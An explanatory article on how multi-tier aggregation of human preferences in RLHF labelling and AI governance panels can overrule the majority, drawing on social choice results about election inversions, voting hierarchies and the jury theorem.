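# How Layered Aggregation Distorts Preferences in AI Feedback and Governance

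## Layers of aggregation in AI feedback and governance

Preference aggregation means combining many people's judgements into one. Elections do this, and so does a company that pays people to compare chatbot replies and then trains its chatbot on their choices. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions such as voting, offers tools for assessing whether the combined judgement fairly reflects the individual ones. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many machine learning systems already apply some voting rule, often implicitly and without anyone examining its merits.

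People's preferences about how AI should behave are often combined in several stages before anyone acts on them. Groups each report a view, and somebody else combines their reports. Each stage that takes in many reports and passes on fewer is a tier. Voting theorists have long known that adding a second tier can change the result. John Stuart Mill complained in 1861 that democracy as then practised gave power to "a majority of the majority", who might be a minority of the whole. Wodak (2024), in *Which Majority Should Rule?*, reads this passage as an early account of a problem now widely studied in research on elections. AI developers have also built tiers, mostly for cost and convenience, and some of these have the structure Mill criticized.

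### How human judgements train a language model

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model receives the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It adds George W. Bush's name, then continues with a governor, a senator and stray web-page text. Developers must train such a model further to turn it into an assistant. The part of this training that uses people's opinions is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

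*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later systems. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons, each labeled with the reply the contractor preferred.

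From these labels OpenAI trained a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number as the reply's score. Developers usually connect scores to choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 0.69 for A predicts that two people in three will prefer it. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Where people disagree, the fitted scores are a compromise between their preferences, and that compromise follows a voting rule even if the developer didn't intend one.

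In the last step, the language model, called the policy at this stage, writes replies to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Contractors preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained this way to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

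Voters in an election normally choose among a fixed list of candidates. In RLHF, *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out, each evaluator sees a small sample of the possible replies, and the reward model has to score replies that nobody has judged. A mistake in combining labels can therefore spread well beyond the pair of replies where it arose, and it can also grow. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that when developers push the policy hard towards high scores, even a small gap between two replies' scores can greatly change how often the model produces each of them.

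Preference labels now come from language models as well as people. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more, and that of a model's judgement at less than a cent. Developers now mix the two, mostly without disclosing the proportions. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of this approach, a model compares replies using written principles. People's preferences then enter through whoever wrote the principles, and combining many views about what the principles should be is also an aggregation problem.

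### What stands between a person and a decision

An annotator pool is the people whose judgements of model outputs a developer combines into training labels. Pooling does not always involve a vote. For InstructGPT, most comparisons had only one labeller each, because paying several contractors to do the same work cost too much. Each labeller's choice went into the training data unchanged, and the choices were combined only in training the reward model. Two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that multiple labels per comparison would have helped them find the contested cases.

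According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems that collect several judgements per comparison take a majority vote, keep the winner as the label and discard the split as noise. This adds a layer of aggregation, because a few annotators' votes decide each comparison before the reward model learns from thousands of winners. Developers can instead average the judgements or release them individually. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset had five annotators per item and at first gave only their mean scores, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that an update added the individual annotations.

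A panel is a group, often drawn from one region, that reports a collective view to a higher tier. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that developers who cannot ask everyone could borrow from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers select members to mirror a population, or let the people affected elect representatives. Panels could do more than compare replies. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list decisions throughout development that a collective view could influence, starting with whether to build the system at all. They also observe that a few people inside companies still make most of these decisions. Some companies have experimented with outside input, however. Anthropic has trained models on principles that outside groups drew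 up, and OpenAI has run a public-input programme.

The newest kind of tier is the digest, a text summary of many people's views, now usually written by a language model. Free-form comments are natural for people to give and reveal a good deal about what they want, but they are hard to train on or count. Conitzer and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model might convert them into formal preference data, such as a partial ranking. A more obvious use is to help an official who has a week to read ten thousand comments. Unlike the other tiers, a digest has no written rule for combining views, so nobody can check whether the rule was followed, as they can with a majority vote, even though majority vote may be a poor rule.

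These tiers can stack. A panel might deliberate, a model might summarise the discussion, and company staff might then use the summary to rewrite the labelling instructions. Staff who write the instructions can influence what the model learns even without the earlier steps. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions for their contractors and answered questions about hard cases, and they acknowledged that the model was therefore partly learning their own preferences.

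### An example: 51, 51 and 10

Suppose three panels of 100 people each compare reply A with reply B.

| Panel | Votes for A | Votes for B | Panel's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 49 | A |
| 2 | 51 | 49 | A |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | B |
| Total | 112 | 188 | A, by two panels to one |

Reply A wins two panels out of three with 112 of the 300 votes, or 37%. The direct majority is the option that most individuals prefer when all are counted together, here B. The indirect majority is the option that wins most groups after each group decides by majority, here A. An inversion occurs when the two differ.

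The word comes from the study of elections. Miller (2011), in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, applies it to contests in which the candidate with the most votes loses because a rival has won more electoral votes or seats. Other scholars call this the compound majority paradox or the referendum paradox. Miller stresses that it can arise with only two candidates, unlike most other voting paradoxes. It can also arise when the groups are equal in size, as the three panels show, but it requires a particular spread of opinion across them. Reply A has barely enough support to carry two panels and gets only ten votes in the third, while B's supporters are concentrated in the one panel B wins. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) states more generally that a majority can lose if the minority's supporters are concentrated in just enough groups to win. How often that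 happens depends on how opinion varies from group to group.

Whether anyone notices depends on what the panels report. A verdict names only a group's winner. A coordinator who receives the verdicts A, A and B knows that A won at least 51 votes in each of two panels and at most 49 in the other. A's total could therefore be anywhere from 102 to 249 of the 300 votes, or 34% to 83%. If the panels instead send tallies, which give the vote counts, the coordinator can add them up and find that B is ahead by 76 votes.

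Addition is enough here because the question has two options and everyone has one vote. Election officials can likewise add precinct totals under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) points out that precincts cannot work separately in this way under instant-runoff voting, where voters rank the candidates and officials eliminate the weakest in rounds.

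The choice between verdicts and tallies can reverse a reward model's ranking of the two replies, even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose a developer trains the model on all 300 individual choices. The Bradley–Terry formula fits them best when r(A) − r(B) equals the natural logarithm of 112/188, about −0.52, so B scores higher. If the developer instead uses the three verdicts as labels, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 2/1, about +0.69, so A scores higher. Reinforcement learning would then push the policy towards the reply that 63% of the people had rejected.

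### Lost margins, unequal weights and lossy wording

The inversion in the example occurs because each panel passes up only its winner, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a 90–10 split. In real feedback data, the margin can be zero. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them, and any "expert verdict" in those cases depends on a convention for breaking ties.

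Developers also lose information about how strongly a person feels when they simplify that person's answer. Lambert describes early work in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one reply to strongly for the other, and developers reduced each mark to a choice between the two before training. This loss cannot by itself produce an inversion, because a direct majority vote also ignores strength of feeling.

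Summing tallies does not fix the separate problem of unequal weights. Suppose the three panels are fair samples of three regions, two with a million inhabitants each and the third with 40,000. Scaled up to the populations, A now has a direct majority, with about 1,024,000 supporters out of 2,040,000 inhabitants, or 50.2%. B still wins the summed tallies by 188 to 112, because a region with 2% of the people supplied a third of the panel members. Giving groups weight out of proportion to their populations is usually called malapportionment, and some people favour it deliberately. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mostly affects a minority group, annotators from that group should perhaps count for more. Bachmann and colleagues also expect that the weights of different groups will need adjusting from one decision to the next, and they want those adjustments to be decided democratically.

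Lossy wording is a problem specific to digests. Suppose a summary of the first panel reads "members preferred A, though some saw merit in B", and a summary of the third reads "members preferred B, though some saw merit in A". Both are accurate, but a reader would assume that the two panels split by the same margin in opposite directions. A digest can also leave out a view that many people held or give a vivid comment more space than its support deserves, which an honest count cannot do. Asking for numbers in a digest helps only if someone has counted the members' views.

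### Which pipelines pass up verdicts, and does it matter?

Calling an inversion a distortion treats the direct majority as the standard, which some people reject. Wodak defends this standard but lists several theorists who seem content for a majority of districts to prevail over a majority of voters, and others who want to constrain majority rule or drop it altogether. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the more basic idea that AI systems should aim at humanity's aggregate preferences. People who accept either objection can still use the direct majority to measure how far a tiered procedure departs from a plain count of everybody.

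It is hard to tell from outside which AI pipelines pass verdicts, rather than individual choices, up to the next layer. A developer who trains on majority labels adds an inner vote that can invert the overall result, while one who feeds each annotator's choice into training separately does not. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that most developers disclose little about how they recruit or train annotators, and that the makers of major models virtually stopped describing them after 2022.

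Even where a pipeline passes up each group's verdict instead of its vote tally, the harm may be small. If the groups are similar and the majorities are large, verdicts and tallies give the same result. A developer can also argue that disagreement among annotators is mostly error, so taking the majority label cleans the data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that, on a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, training on majority labels seems to make a model overconfident about exactly the posts that people dispute. The paper only hypothesizes that this extends to reward models, and it notes that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could mean that one annotator misread the post.

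*Whose Gold?* found that crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual items, but both groups ranked the six tested models in the same order. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have had a 0.86 probability of changing the order.

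## How two layers of majority voting can overrule the majority

In the earlier example, three panels chose a reply that only 37% of their members wanted. An even smaller minority can win in the same way. Suppose g groups of s people each choose between A and B by majority vote, and the option chosen by the most groups wins. Both g and s are odd, which rules out ties. A third layer of voting would allow still smaller minorities to win.

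### The smallest winning minority

To win, A needs (g + 1)/2 of the groups and at least (s + 1)/2 votes in each of them. It needs no votes at all in the others. The smallest number of votes that can win is therefore (g + 1)(s + 1)/4. As a share of all gs voters, that is

smallest winning share = (g + 1)(s + 1) / (4gs)

With 15 voters in three groups of five, the formula gives 4 × 6 / 60, or 40%, which is six votes:

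| Group | Votes for A | Votes for B | Group's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | B |
| Total | 6 | 9 | A, by two groups to one |

Five votes would not be enough for A to win, because it would have at most two votes in one of the two groups it needs. Swapping g and s leaves the formula unchanged, so six votes can also beat nine when the 15 people form five groups of three. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, uses that arrangement to illustrate inversions. The party with nine votes wins two districts unanimously but loses the other three by two votes to one.

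The formula can also be written as ¼ × (1 + 1/g) × (1 + 1/s), which falls towards 25% as g and s both grow. With 11 groups of 11, a minority of just under 30% can win, and with 51 groups of 101, a minority of 25.7% can. If there are only three groups, or only three people in each group, the smallest winning share stays above a third however large the other number is.

In the extreme case, B loses with almost 75% of the votes. About half of the voters belong to groups that A barely wins, and nearly half of those voters, or about a quarter of the total, vote for B without effect. The other half belong to groups that B wins unanimously, where about half as many votes would have been enough.

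In the 2011 study of election inversions, Miller calls this the 25%–75% rule and traces it to the 1940s. E. E. Schattschneider noted it in passing in the 1942 book *Party Government*, and Kenneth May treated it more formally in a 1948 mathematics paper. Miller also cites a 2008 result by Christopher Chambers which shows, in effect, that any two-tier electoral rule that treats the candidates alike can produce inversions. Replacing the second majority vote with another even-handed way of combining the groups' winners would therefore not solve the problem.

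### Two models of chance

The 25% bound describes the worst arrangement of votes, which might almost never occur. In the 1948 paper, May also tried to calculate how often inversions should happen, and Miller knows of no earlier theoretical work on them. Such a calculation requires an assumption about how likely each pattern of votes is, and researchers commonly use one of two.

Under impartial culture, each voter chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin. Under impartial anonymous culture, every possible vote count in a group is equally likely, so in a group of five, each of the six possible counts for A, from zero to five, has a probability of one in six. With coin tosses, A would be ten times as likely to get three votes as five. The second model is "anonymous" because it assigns probabilities to vote counts, regardless of who cast which vote.

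In large groups, the second model amounts to drawing each group's support for A independently at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Some researchers use the model's name only for a version in which a single draw applies to all groups, which gives very different results, as shown below. Until then, "uniform shares" means a separate draw for each group.

The 15 voters are few enough to count every case by hand. If A wins groups 1 and 2 but has fewer than half of the votes, only four patterns are possible:

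| A's votes in groups 1, 2 and 3 | A's total | Ways to produce the pattern with 15 coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 100 |
| 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 500 |
| 3, 4, 0 | 7 | 50 |
| 4, 3, 0 | 7 | 50 |

The odd group out could be any of the three, and the minority option could be A or B, so every figure is multiplied by six. With uniform shares, that gives 24 inversions among 216 equally likely sets of counts, or 11.1%. With coin tosses, it gives 4,200 inversions among 32,768 equally likely sets of votes, or 12.8%. The most extreme case, a win with only six votes, happens in fewer than 2% of the coin-toss elections. Most inversions end eight votes to seven.

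### Three large groups

For larger groups, the inversion rate can be calculated with geometry instead of by counting cases. *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* (Feix, Lepelley and colleagues, 2002) shows that, with uniform shares, the rate for three groups rises from 11.1% with five voters each and approaches exactly 12.5% as the groups grow.

Deriving the one-in-eight result takes two steps. First, A is as likely to win each group as to lose it, so the eight possible patterns of wins and losses are equally likely. In two of them, the same option wins all three groups and so must also have an overall majority. The other six are 2–1 splits, so the probability of a split is 3/4.

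Second, suppose A wins groups 1 and 2 and loses group 3. Let x and y be the distances by which A exceeds 50% in the first two groups, and z the distance by which it falls short in the third. Measure each as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so that all three lie between 0 and 1. B has more votes overall exactly when

z > x + y

With uniform shares, every combination of x, y and z is equally likely. The probability of an inversion is therefore the volume of the part of a unit cube in which z exceeds x + y. That part is a pyramid with a triangular base of area 1/2 and a height of 1, so its volume is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6. Multiplying the two steps gives

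3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8, or 12.5%

For coin tosses, the same researchers find an inversion rate of 16.2%. A 2–1 split is just as likely as before, but it now produces an inversion 21.6% of the time instead of 16.7%. Coin tosses produce many margins that are small compared with the occasional large one, so one group's large margin more often outweighs two small margins in the other direction. All the margins are tiny in absolute terms, and in a group of a million coin-tossers, A's share typically lands within about 0.05 of a percentage point of 50%. But the inversion rate depends only on the margins' relative sizes.

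### Many groups and uneven margins

In evenly balanced contests, errors in individual groups don't cancel out as the number of groups grows. Feix and colleagues calculated how often two layers of voting overrule the majority for up to five groups, then simulated a million elections for each larger number. For odd numbers of groups, the rate climbed quickly and levelled off near 20.5% for coin tosses and 16.5% for uniform shares.

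| Number of large groups | Coin tosses | Uniform shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Many (simulated) | about 20.5% | about 16.5% |

The exact limits are slightly higher. According to *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion* (de Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018), May proved that the rate for uniform shares tends to 1/6, or 16.7%. Hinich, Mickelsen and Ordeshook found 20.6% for the coin-toss case in 1975.

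*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2012) disputed the uniform-share figures. It used software that measures the volumes of many-sided shapes and obtained 15.9% for five groups instead of 14.3%. The lower figure is easy to check. A 3–2 split has a probability of 20/32 and produces an inversion with probability 27/120, while a 4–1 split has a probability of 10/32 and produces one with probability 1/120. Together these come to 55/384, or 14.3%. *Three ways to compute accurately the probability of the referendum paradox* (Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet, 2011) had already responded to an earlier version of the challenge by explaining the source of the disagreement and offering further methods of calculation.

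Why do the rates settle at these particular values? Give each group two scores. The first is A's margin there, which is negative if A loses. The second is +1 if A wins the group and −1 if it loses. The sign of the first total shows which option has the direct majority, and the sign of the second shows which has the indirect majority. With many independent groups and no overall favourite, both totals follow bell curves centred on zero. Two such totals have opposite signs with probability

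arccos(ρ) / π

where ρ is the correlation between them, a measure of how closely they move together. In this case

ρ = average size of the margins / root-mean-square size of the margins

The root-mean-square is the square root of the average squared margin, so it gives extra weight to large margins. For uniform shares, ρ is √3/2, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees, and dividing that by 180 degrees gives 1/6. For coin tosses, ρ is about 0.80 and the angle is about 37 degrees, which gives 20.6%.

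The formula also shows that inversions require uneven margins. If the winner's margin were the same in every group, ρ would be 1, and the option that won more groups would also have more votes. Suppose instead that the winner's share is 2 percentage points above 50% in nine groups out of ten and 40 points above it in the tenth. If each option is equally likely to win any group, ρ falls to 0.45, and about 35% of contests with many groups end in an inversion. This happens because the narrow groups determine which option wins more groups, while the few lopsided ones largely determine which has more votes.

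### What happens when one option has a real lead

The rate of one in five or six applies only to contests without a favourite. Feix and colleagues ask whether it is too high, and point out that both models describe extremely close elections. Coin tosses clearly produce close results. Uniform shares usually do too, even though one group might give A 5% and another 95%, because these differences largely average out. With 51 groups, A's overall share has a standard deviation of only about four percentage points around 50%.

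Feix and colleagues therefore looked for a way to give one option a lead. Biasing the coin doesn't work. If each voter has a 51% chance of choosing A and each group has a million voters, A wins essentially every group and inversions vanish, because the coin-toss model doesn't let groups differ in their underlying opinions.

Feix and colleagues next tilted the probabilities towards A while still allowing group shares anywhere from 0% to 100%. They chose the tilt by maximum entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond a given average. With average support for A at 55%, the inversion rate fell only slowly as they added groups and stayed close to the rate without a lead. They found the model unrealistic because it still produced many groups that were almost unanimous for one side or the other.

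Their third model narrows the range. Let E be A's average lead over 50%, and let D be the furthest a group's share can lie from the average. Each group's share is then equally likely to fall anywhere between

50% + E − D and 50% + E + D

If E is 2 percentage points and D is 10, the groups range from 42% to 62%. The inversion rate depends only on the ratio E/D, because doubling both numbers doubles every group's distance from 50% without changing who wins each group or who wins overall. An average of 51% with groups between 46% and 56% therefore has the same inversion rate as an average of 55% with groups between 30% and 80%.

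| E/D | Groups' range if D is 10 points | Inversion rate, 3 groups | Inversion rate, 51 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% to 60% | 12.5% | about 16.5% |
| 0.2 | 42% to 62% | 13.2% | about 7% |
| 0.3 | 43% to 63% | 13.2% | about 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 45% to 65% | 10.2% | negligible |

With 51 groups, the risk falls steeply. At a ratio of 0.2, A has a 60% chance of winning any particular group. It has roughly a 7% chance of winning fewer than 26 of the 51 groups, but less than a 1% chance of losing the overall vote. In most of this model's inversions, therefore, the favourite wins the overall vote but loses most of the groups. At a ratio of 0.3, A's chance in each group rises to 65%, and losing most of the groups becomes rare. Feix and colleagues call the inversion rate completely negligible when the ratio exceeds 0.3 and there are more than 40 groups.

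A small number of groups gives far less protection. Feix and colleagues derived an exact formula for three large groups. Writing p for E/D, the inversion rate is

(1 + 3p² − 8p³) / 8

as long as p is at most 1/3, and a second formula covers larger ratios. The rate actually rises a little at first, from 12.5% to about 13%, and is still around 10% at a ratio of 0.5. Three panels whose support for A ranges from 45% to 65% would thus overrule the majority about one time in ten, even though A's average lead is five points. With so few groups, two can easily fall just below 50% while the third is well above it.

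E is an expected lead, so the lead in an actual count can be smaller or larger. In the 51-group example with D at 10 points, the counted average is typically within about 0.8 points of its expected value. The table averages over all the counts that the same underlying opinions could produce, so it doesn't directly give the risk for a single count that shows a two-point lead.

### Groups that share the same opinions

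All the models with varying group shares assume that each group's leaning is independent of the others'. De Mouzon and colleagues drop this assumption. They draw one probability at random between 0% and 100%, and everyone in all three groups votes for A with that probability.

Inversions now become much rarer. For the 15 voters in three groups of five, the rate is 4.2%, compared with 11.1% when each group has its own draw. It also shrinks as the groups grow. De Mouzon and colleagues calculated the rate for groups of up to about 100 million people and found that it approaches

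0.131 / √n

where n is the number of people in each group. That is about 1.3% for groups of 100 and 0.13% for groups of 10,000. They inferred the constant 0.131 from numerical results, but they also proved upper and lower bounds that force the rate towards zero. They cite a separate proof by Kazuya Kikuchi that extends this to any number of groups, with any populations and voting weights.

If 53% of people everywhere favour A, three large groups will almost certainly all choose A. The groups are likely to disagree only if the shared level of support is so close to 50% that random variation can tip them either way, and the larger the groups, the closer it must be. The coin-toss model also assumes the same level of support everywhere but fixes it at exactly 50%, so its inversion rate for three groups stays at 16.2% however large they become.

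The risk of an inversion therefore depends heavily on how the groups are formed. If an organiser divides a population at random into large groups, each will have nearly the same level of support, and an inversion requires a near-tie in the overall vote. Groups formed by region, language or profession may have different leanings, and the much higher inversion rates for independent groups are then relevant.

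### When the typical group differs from the average

Even the models with a lead leave out systematic differences between groups, which can also cause inversions. Feix and colleagues describe their approach as a "veil of ignorance", in which no group has a known, lasting leaning different from the rest. Miller likewise notes that random elections contain no systematic distribution effects, meaning geographical patterns that let one side win more groups with the same number of votes. The models can therefore isolate the risk from the voting procedure, but they can't show how often inversions will happen in a particular population.

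For equal groups, however, an inversion happens exactly when the median and the average of A's shares fall on opposite sides of 50%, whatever the pattern of support. If the groups are ordered by their support for A, whichever option wins the middle group also wins most of the groups, so the median share determines the indirect majority, while the average share determines the direct one. In the 15-voter example, A's shares are 60%, 60% and 0%, so A wins the indirect vote with a median of 60% but loses the direct vote with an average of 40%.

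An inversion is easier when overall support is nearly even, because a small gap between the median and the average can then put them on opposite sides of 50%. Unevenly spread margins create this gap. In the model based on E/D, the likely shares are symmetrical around their average, so with many groups the median and the average end up close together. If A has a clear lead, both are then above 50%, so adding groups reduces the risk of an inversion.

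Lopsided support has the opposite effect. Suppose each group has a two-thirds chance of giving A 51% and a one-third chance of giving it 10%, the same mix as in the three-panel example. With three groups, the probability of an inversion is 44%. With 51 groups it is about 99%, because A almost always wins most groups narrowly while its average support stays near 37%.

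## What more layers, group size and tie rules do

With two tiers of majority voting, slightly more than a quarter of the voters can be enough to win. Every further tier lowers that minimum. Galam (2016), in *Geometric Vulnerability of Democratic Institutions Against Lobbying*, models a hierarchy in which groups of r people each elect a representative by majority. The representatives form new groups of r, which elect the next level, and so on through n tiers. To win, an option needs only a bare majority in a bare majority of the groups at each level, so the smallest winning number of votes is

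((r + 1)/2)ⁿ out of rⁿ

With groups of three, that is 2ⁿ votes out of 3ⁿ, a share of (2/3)ⁿ.

| Tiers of three | Voters | Fewest votes that can win | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 44.4% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 1.7% |

With enough tiers, the share can fall as close to zero as you like.

If every voter independently supports an option with the same probability, Galam calculates that it wins with eight of 27 votes at most 0.016% of the time. Less extreme inversions are common. Galam's counts of all the vote patterns in which the minority wins imply that, if voters choose by coin toss, inversions occur 10.5% of the time with nine voters in two tiers and 19.5% of the time with 27 voters in three tiers. In about 60% of the three-tier inversions, the winner has 13 votes and the loser 14.

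Galam worries more about deliberate placement. Among 27 voters, a lobby that gets eight supporters into the right seats wins however the other 19 vote. There are 2,187 ways to choose those eight seats, and more than 14 million ways to choose the 16 seats needed among 81 voters, so an observer would struggle to spot the plan.

### Equal roles, but not equal counts

A tree of equal groups doesn't favour anyone, so it is hard to say whom it treats unfairly. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) starts from Kenneth May's 1952 theorem on votes between two options. The theorem shows that majority rule is the only rule that treats the options alike, responds to every increase in support, and gives the same result whenever two people swap votes.

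Tiered voting fails the swapping condition. Suppose voters 1 to 9 are divided, in numerical order, into three counties of three. Voters 1 to 5 support A, and voters 6 to 9 support B. A wins the first two counties and the election. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, A still has five votes out of nine, but B now wins the last two counties and the election.

Bartholdi and colleagues propose a weaker condition called equity. A voting rule is equitable if, for any two voters, everyone's places can be rearranged so that one voter takes the other's place and the result stays the same however people vote. A tree of equal groups meets this condition because members can trade places within a group and whole groups can trade places too. A committee whose chair can overrule the members does not meet it.

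Equity alone does little to protect a majority. The researchers prove that the smallest number of voters who can win in an equitable tree with n voters can be as low as about n^0.63, a minimum reached with groups of three. Some other equitable rules let even fewer people win. In one, everybody sits on a row committee and a column committee, and if a whole row and a whole column agree, their choice wins. Otherwise a simple majority decides. With 10,000 people on a square grid, 199 can win. No equitable rule can let fewer than √n people win, or 100 here. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) describes another equitable rule, for nine voters, in which certain sets of four can win, as in the two-tier tree.

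A stricter version of the condition requires that every pair of voters be able to take the place of every other pair. For almost all sizes of electorate, majority rule is the only rule that meets this requirement and May's other two conditions. A tree fails it because two people in the same group can't trade places with two people in different groups. Each person has the same role, but the effect of their vote depends on who else is in their group.

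### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting large majorities is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose one of two options is correct and each voter independently picks it with the same probability p, which is above one half. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If p is 55%, a majority of three people is right 57.5% of the time, a majority of 27 people 70.0%, and a majority of 81 people 81.7%. If p is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

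The theorem assumes that one option is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. Preferences usually don't meet this assumption. Someone who prefers short replies isn't mistaken just because most people prefer long ones.

The same arithmetic can still apply to preferences if the voters are a random sample. Suppose 55% of a large population prefers A, and an organiser picks 27 people at random. Each has a 55% chance of preferring A, so p is the share of the population that prefers A, and "accuracy" is the chance that the procedure picks the option most of the population prefers. Galam uses the model this way. Errors come only from who happens to be in the sample and how the procedure combines their votes, since no voter is wrong.

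### Three tiers compared with one vote

With groups of three, an option wins a group if it gets two or three votes. If each member supports it with probability p, the chance that the group supports it is

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

To find the result for the next tier, put p′ back into the formula as the new p. Starting from 55%, three tiers give

55% → 57.5% → 61.1% → 66.4%

Each tier is more accurate than the one below, but a single direct vote of the same 27 people would be more accurate than the full tree, at 70.0%. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, measure this kind of loss by effective group size, the number of people who would reach the same accuracy in one direct vote. The three-tier tree of 27 voters has an effective group size of about 17.

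The waste grows with the number of tiers. Seven tiers of three involve 2,187 people and reach 98.3%, which a direct vote could match with roughly 450. The number of voters in a tall hierarchy makes up for the harm the tiers do, so an organiser who sees it nearly always agree with the majority might conclude that the tiers are harmless.

*Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* proves that the direct vote always wins this comparison. For any p above 50% and below 100%, and the same number of independent voters, it is more accurate than a tree with two or more tiers. The case of nine voters shows why. The direct vote and the tree disagree only when there is an inversion, which always has a 5–4 split. In 27 patterns, the correct option has four votes and the tree rescues it. In another 27, the correct option has five votes and the tree rejects it. Five correct votes are likelier than four,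 so the tree loses more than it gains. The direct vote's advantage is

27p⁵(1 − p)⁴ − 27p⁴(1 − p)⁵

When each voter has a 55% chance of being right, layering lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The same pairing works in larger trees. For every set of votes where the tree picks the correct option against the majority, reversing every vote gives a more likely set where the tree rejects the correct option.

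### The worst way to divide people into groups

Suppose an organiser must choose how to group 81 people. In the table, each person has a 55% chance of picking the correct option, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Fewest votes that can win | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One direct vote | 41 | 81.7% |
| 3 groups of 27 | 28 | 78.5% |
| 27 groups of 3 | 28 | 78.5% |
| 9 groups of 9 | 25 | 77.7% |
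| Four tiers of 3 | 16 | 73.7% |

Among the two-tier arrangements, nine groups of nine is the least accurate. Researchers had earlier conjectured that many small groups are better than a few large ones. That is true when the two numbers are swapped, although 27 groups of three are only about 0.02 percentage points more accurate than three groups of 27 here. But accuracy doesn't rise steadily as the groups get smaller. Kao and Couzin found in simulations that it was lowest with about √N groups of √N people, where N is the total number of people. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* then proved this for large electorates and found the same pattern numerically in small ones.

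Very large and very small groups both bring the procedure closer to a direct vote, since one group of 81 removes the second tier and 81 groups of one remove the first. With group sizes in between, both tiers discard vote margins. The same paper extends the result to more tiers, where accuracy is lowest when groups are the same size at every tier. For 729 people in three tiers, that means groups of nine.

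Group size matters less than whether there are groups at all, as Kao and Couzin also observed. In the table, the best and worst two-tier arrangements differ by less than one point, but even the best is more than three points below the direct vote.

### When ties go to the incumbent

Groups with an even number of members need a rule for ties, and a common one is to keep things as they are unless a majority wants a change. *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting* (Galam, 2013) shows what happens when a hierarchy applies this rule at every level.

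Suppose groups of four choose between a challenger and an incumbent. The challenger needs three or four votes, because a 2–2 tie goes to the incumbent. If the challenger's support is p, its chance of winning a group is

p′ = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) = 4p³ − 3p⁴

If 70% of people support the challenger, 26% of groups tie, and the incumbent wins all of them. Repeating the formula gives

| Tier | Challenger's chance of winning a group |
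|---|---|
| Voters | 70.0% |
| 1 | 65.2% |
| 2 | 56.6% |
| 3 | 41.7% |
| 4 | 20.0% |
| 5 | 2.7% |
| 6 | 0.008% |

(Galam prints 66% for the first tier, but the formula gives 65.2%.) After three tiers, an option that 70% of people want is less likely to win than the incumbent. After six tiers, it wins about once in 13,000 contests.

The turning point is the level of support that a tier leaves unchanged. Setting p′ equal to p and removing the trivial solutions 0 and 1 leaves 3p² − p − 1 = 0, so

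p = (1 + √13)/6, or about 76.8%

Above this threshold, the challenger's chances rise with each tier, and below it they fall. In a tall hierarchy, the incumbent therefore needs the support of only about 23% of people. It can need even fewer if its supporters are placed in the best possible way. It wins a group with two votes out of four, so with three tiers it can survive with eight supporters out of 64, or 12.5%.

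Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, reports a simulation of this process with 16,384 people at the bottom. Challengers with 68.6% and 76.1% support lost, and a challenger with 77.1% won. In the 68.6% case, no representative above the fourth level supported the challenger. The president, who could see only the levels just below, would have seen unanimous support for the incumbent.

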